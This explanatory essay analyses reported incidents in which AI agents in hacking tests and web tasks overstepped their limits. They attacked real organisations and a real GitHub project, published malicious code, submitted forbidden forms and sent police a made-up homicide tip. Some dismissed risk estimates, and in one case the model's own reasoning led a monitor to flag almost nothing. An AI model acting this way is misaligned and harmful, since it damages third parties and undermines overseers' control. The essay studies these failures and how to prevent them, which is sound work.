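The environment shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours, before the model had finished. The model then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. On that basis it broke into a real organisation's systems, which it mistook for a target meant for other competitors. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

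In July Anthropic cautiously treated this as a sign that newer models respond better. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* still reported that view in October, when it was already out of date. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 300 actions 82% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they aren't, a model that continues once might continue indefinitely.

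### What a certificate or a date can show

Mythos 5's argument fails because its evidence was equally likely whether or not its conclusion was true, which is also why ChatGPT's confirmations should not have persuaded Allan Brooks. Under Bayes' rule, evidence $E$ multiplies the odds of a simulation ($S$) against a real environment ($R$) by the ratio $P(E \mid S)/P(E \mid R)$. The prompt said the environment was a simulation, so the odds reasonably favoured one at first, but evidence with a ratio of 1 should not have raised them.

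An unfamiliar certificate authority is weak evidence of a simulation, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A simulation might well use an invented authority, but a model will also fail to recognise some real ones because they are new or rarely mentioned in its training text.

The date is even weaker evidence for a simulation. Developers release a model after its training data end, and people then use it for months or years. In real use, the date is therefore almost always later than the events the model has read about, so $P(E \mid R)$ is close to 1, and a late date can't be much more likely in a simulation. If a fifth of simulations used an older date, the ratio would be 0.8, and seeing "2026" would be slight evidence for reality.

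Mythos 5 was not the only model to doubt the date. While deciding whether the internet was real, the research model considered that the date might not really be June 2026 and that it might be in a "future-dated" replica. In tests that Anthropic built afterwards, a Claude model rejected the stated date of August 2026, reasoning that "reality" was 2025. Training data can give a model a strong sense of the present, but that sense is out of date by the time anyone uses the model.

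A model that gets the date right can still mistake real systems or people for part of a test. From 25 to 28 July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 122 hacking tests with models that included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of the tests, it found 19 cases in which an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub was real, but the model seems to have decided that the project's developers were part of the test.

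Anthropic pointed out in July that a realistic target would not be clear evidence that a system is real, because designers of hacking exercises include realistic details on purpose. That is a fair defence of the models, but by the same reasoning, realism is not evidence of a simulation either. Yet Mythos 5 responded to a number of genuine web domains by writing that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

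The research model's theory of a complete replica fits everything the model observed, but it was very improbable to begin with. The table compares it with two other explanations, using invented starting probabilities.

| Explanation | Before reaching the internet | After reaching what looks like the whole internet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with no internet, as the prompt said | 98.9% | 0% |
| Real internet, connected by mistake | 1% | 91% |
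| Complete replica of the internet | 0.1% | 9% |

The observation rules out the first explanation. It is equally likely under the other two, so the odds between them remain ten to one in favor of a misconfigured network, since networks are often misconfigured and a convincing copy of the whole internet would be an enormous project. The model should therefore have suspected an error in the setup, even though it had good reason to believe the prompt at first.

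### Judging the same evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of it the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly called the evidence a sign of the real internet only 1% of the time. For the period when the research model was debating the question, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% during the run.

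Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but its comparison with the separate copies exaggerates the bias. The copies had not read the prompt describing the environment as a simulation, and a model that has read it should need stronger evidence before deciding that something is real. Anthropic also asked the copies a direct question, whereas 27% of Mythos 5's reasoning during the run did not address the matter. A fairer test would give the copies the same prompt and ask only whether each result pointed to a real system or a simulation.

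The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, that rate had fallen to near zero, even though the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown. The rate rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the model's long history into a summary. This suggests that the model's answers had been influenced by its own earlier text, in which it repeatedly described its situation as a simulation, much as ChatGPT's earlier praise influenced its later replies to Brooks.

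A reminder of the rules also became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

### Whether the belief drove the actions

Better evidence should have stopped Mythos 5 if it attacked because it sincerely believed that the internet was simulated, but it went ahead about as often when given such evidence. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding technical signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them. In one replay it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation,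 and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Only telling the model outright that the system was real had a large effect. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model could therefore act on the distinction between real and simulated systems, but when it was merely unsure, it continued.

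The GitHub case looks worse. In August AISI wrote in a technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI and Anthropic published further reviews on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

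Opus 4.7 needed a different kind of evidence. The next table shows how often it acted against the real company when Anthropic replayed its run with various additions.

| Addition to the transcript | Any action against the company | Intrusive action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
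| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Giving the model more proof that the company existed made almost no difference, which makes sense because it had already accepted that the company was real. Telling it that it lacked permission made a large difference. For Opus 4.7, a warning that "this is real" would therefore be a poor safeguard, and a list of permitted targets would be much better.

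Anthropic also looked for a mismatch between Mythos 5's words and its activations, using a tool that translates activations into English descriptions. For 234 actions, the model wrote that the environment was simulated, but for 44 of these, the tool's description of the activations indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. It is probably safer to say that the model's stated belief did not fit the evidence than that the model secretly knew the environment was real.

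### Stopping at a 5% chance of harm

In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The model answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, the model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, without any new evidence. This was fairly typical. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it claimed to be certain 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

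A 5% chance can be reason enough to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $G$ the value of completing the exercise, and $L$ the harm from attacking a real organisation. If the target is real, the attack achieves nothing useful, so the expected value of continuing is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

Suppose completing the exercise has a value $G$ of 1 and attacking a real organisation does harm $L$ of 100 (both numbers are invented). If the probability $p$ that the target is real is 5%, continuing has an expected value of $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$, while stopping has a value of 0. The break-even probability is $G/(G+L) = 1/101$, or just under 1%, so even the model's revised estimate of 1% to 2% was too high to justify continuing.

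If there is a 5% chance that a system is real, continuing is worse than stopping only if the harm would be more than 19 times the gain. Spreading malicious software or deleting a company's records to finish one run of a test would surely do that much harm. Loading a public webpage would not, so a model doesn't have to stop working whenever it is unsure whether a system is real. Opus 4.7 had even less excuse for continuing, because on average it gave a 25% probability that its target was a real company unrelated to the exercise.

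Asking is often better than stopping. If asking the operator reduces the payoff by 0.1 units and always gets a correct answer, it is worth $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$, because the model can then finish the exercise whenever the target is simulated. But no one was available to answer during these runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's machine.

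Giving the research model a way to quit might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started where it found its target gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, where it was debating whether the internet was real.

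### Evaluation awareness and simulated training

A model's initial estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation depends partly on its training. Developers train agents largely on imitation websites and programs, where mistakes do no damage. If 999 of every 1,000 training tasks are simulated, a model that always assumes a simulation is right 99.9% of the time. After release, the model does much of its work on real systems, where that assumption is wrong. Anthropic suggests that training may have biased its models toward assuming a simulation.

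There is little direct evidence of models mistaking real computer systems for simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. In one, it paid with a colleague's credit card because this was "a sandbox anyway", which was true. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. On the tasks where the behaviour was concentrated, Claude Opus 5 showed it slightly more often than Mythos 5 at the end of training (0.21% against 0.14%), but Opus 5 behaved better in most of the later tests.

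Training could also teach a model to recognise tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Nolan (2025), in *I think you're testing me*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did too. According to its system card, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Anthropic chose not to report full results from scenarios about blackmail and murder because the model so often said they were tests that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation.

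The hacking incidents show that a model can behave badly in the real world because it believes it is in a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model will behave well in tests and worse elsewhere. Making tests more realistic helps with the usual worry but can worsen the problem seen in these incidents. If a model often meets convincing imitations of GitHub, it has less reason to believe that a convincing GitHub page is real.

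This also makes improvement hard to measure. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents on a simulated internet and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one. In a separate post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic concedes that simulated deployments "are never perfect replicas of real ones".

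One way around the problem is to train models to stop at a boundary whether or not they think it is real. Anthropic has training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy, and its employees found the resulting model much more usable. The company now calls the omission a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the final Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, compared with 2 for a version trained with more of these tasks.

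### The false homicide tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, most of them on ordinary websites rather than in hacking exercises. In the best-known one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

The model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police page about a homicide and filled in the tip form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the sender recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

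These details support Anthropic's provisional view that Haiku 4.5 was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The message reads like a typical tip, with the street name copied from the page and the rest filled in from what such tips usually say. The coverage doesn't show that the model thought the site was fake. It may never have considered whether someone would read the message. That would be a different failure from Mythos 5's long argument that the internet was simulated, although the tip would have looked the same to the police in either case.

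The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A false lead in a murder case is arguably destructive, but the model had to recognise for itself that this form had consequences.

The damage was small. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips, and that police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. The department still considered the incident serious and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and another nine to notify the police. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* quotes the department as saying that a tip is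 "a lead to assess — not an established fact". But checking leads takes investigators' time. Officials have not explained why this tip went to spam, so a better-written one might have got through.

In other cases, models confused practice with reality. In one evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real site and submitted the real form. Haiku 4.5 also submitted several forms despite instructions not to, because it expected another confirmation page. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the government form well but not the homicide tip,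 where the model faced no obstacle.

### Operational failure or poor judgement

In July Anthropic considered the hacking incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It had given the models false information and told them to attack, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them, and the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. Correcting any one of these errors might have prevented some of the intrusions, and closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them.

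By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and it identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Some coverage kept to the earlier account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the environment had accidentally given the model false information "and the model believed it". That describes how the runs began, but it can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real.

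The best evidence that judgement mattered is that different models acted differently in the same position. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and recorded whether each model went ahead on its next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of the replays, most other Claude models held back in more than half, and Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. Every replay had the same misleading prompt and open connection, so these can't explain the difference.

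Newer models did not always do better. In replays from the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 went ahead with the attack nearly every time, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Each replay covered a single turn of a run that another model had started, so the results are a rough guide to how the models would behave from the beginning. Still, they count against Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

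Both explanations are partly right, but their weight differs between incidents. The early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying to leave a broken exercise, so much of the fault lay in the test software. An operational failure gave Mythos 5 the opportunity to publish harmful code, but a careful agent would not have taken it. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish the code after noting that this would be wrong on the real internet.

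The distinction affects what developers should fix. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent the same accident there. It can't do this for released models, which are useful largely because they can act on real systems. Released models normally run with safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests, and it says these would have blocked the intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a human when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

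Such checks work best if they don't rely on the model's account of whether its environment is real. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.
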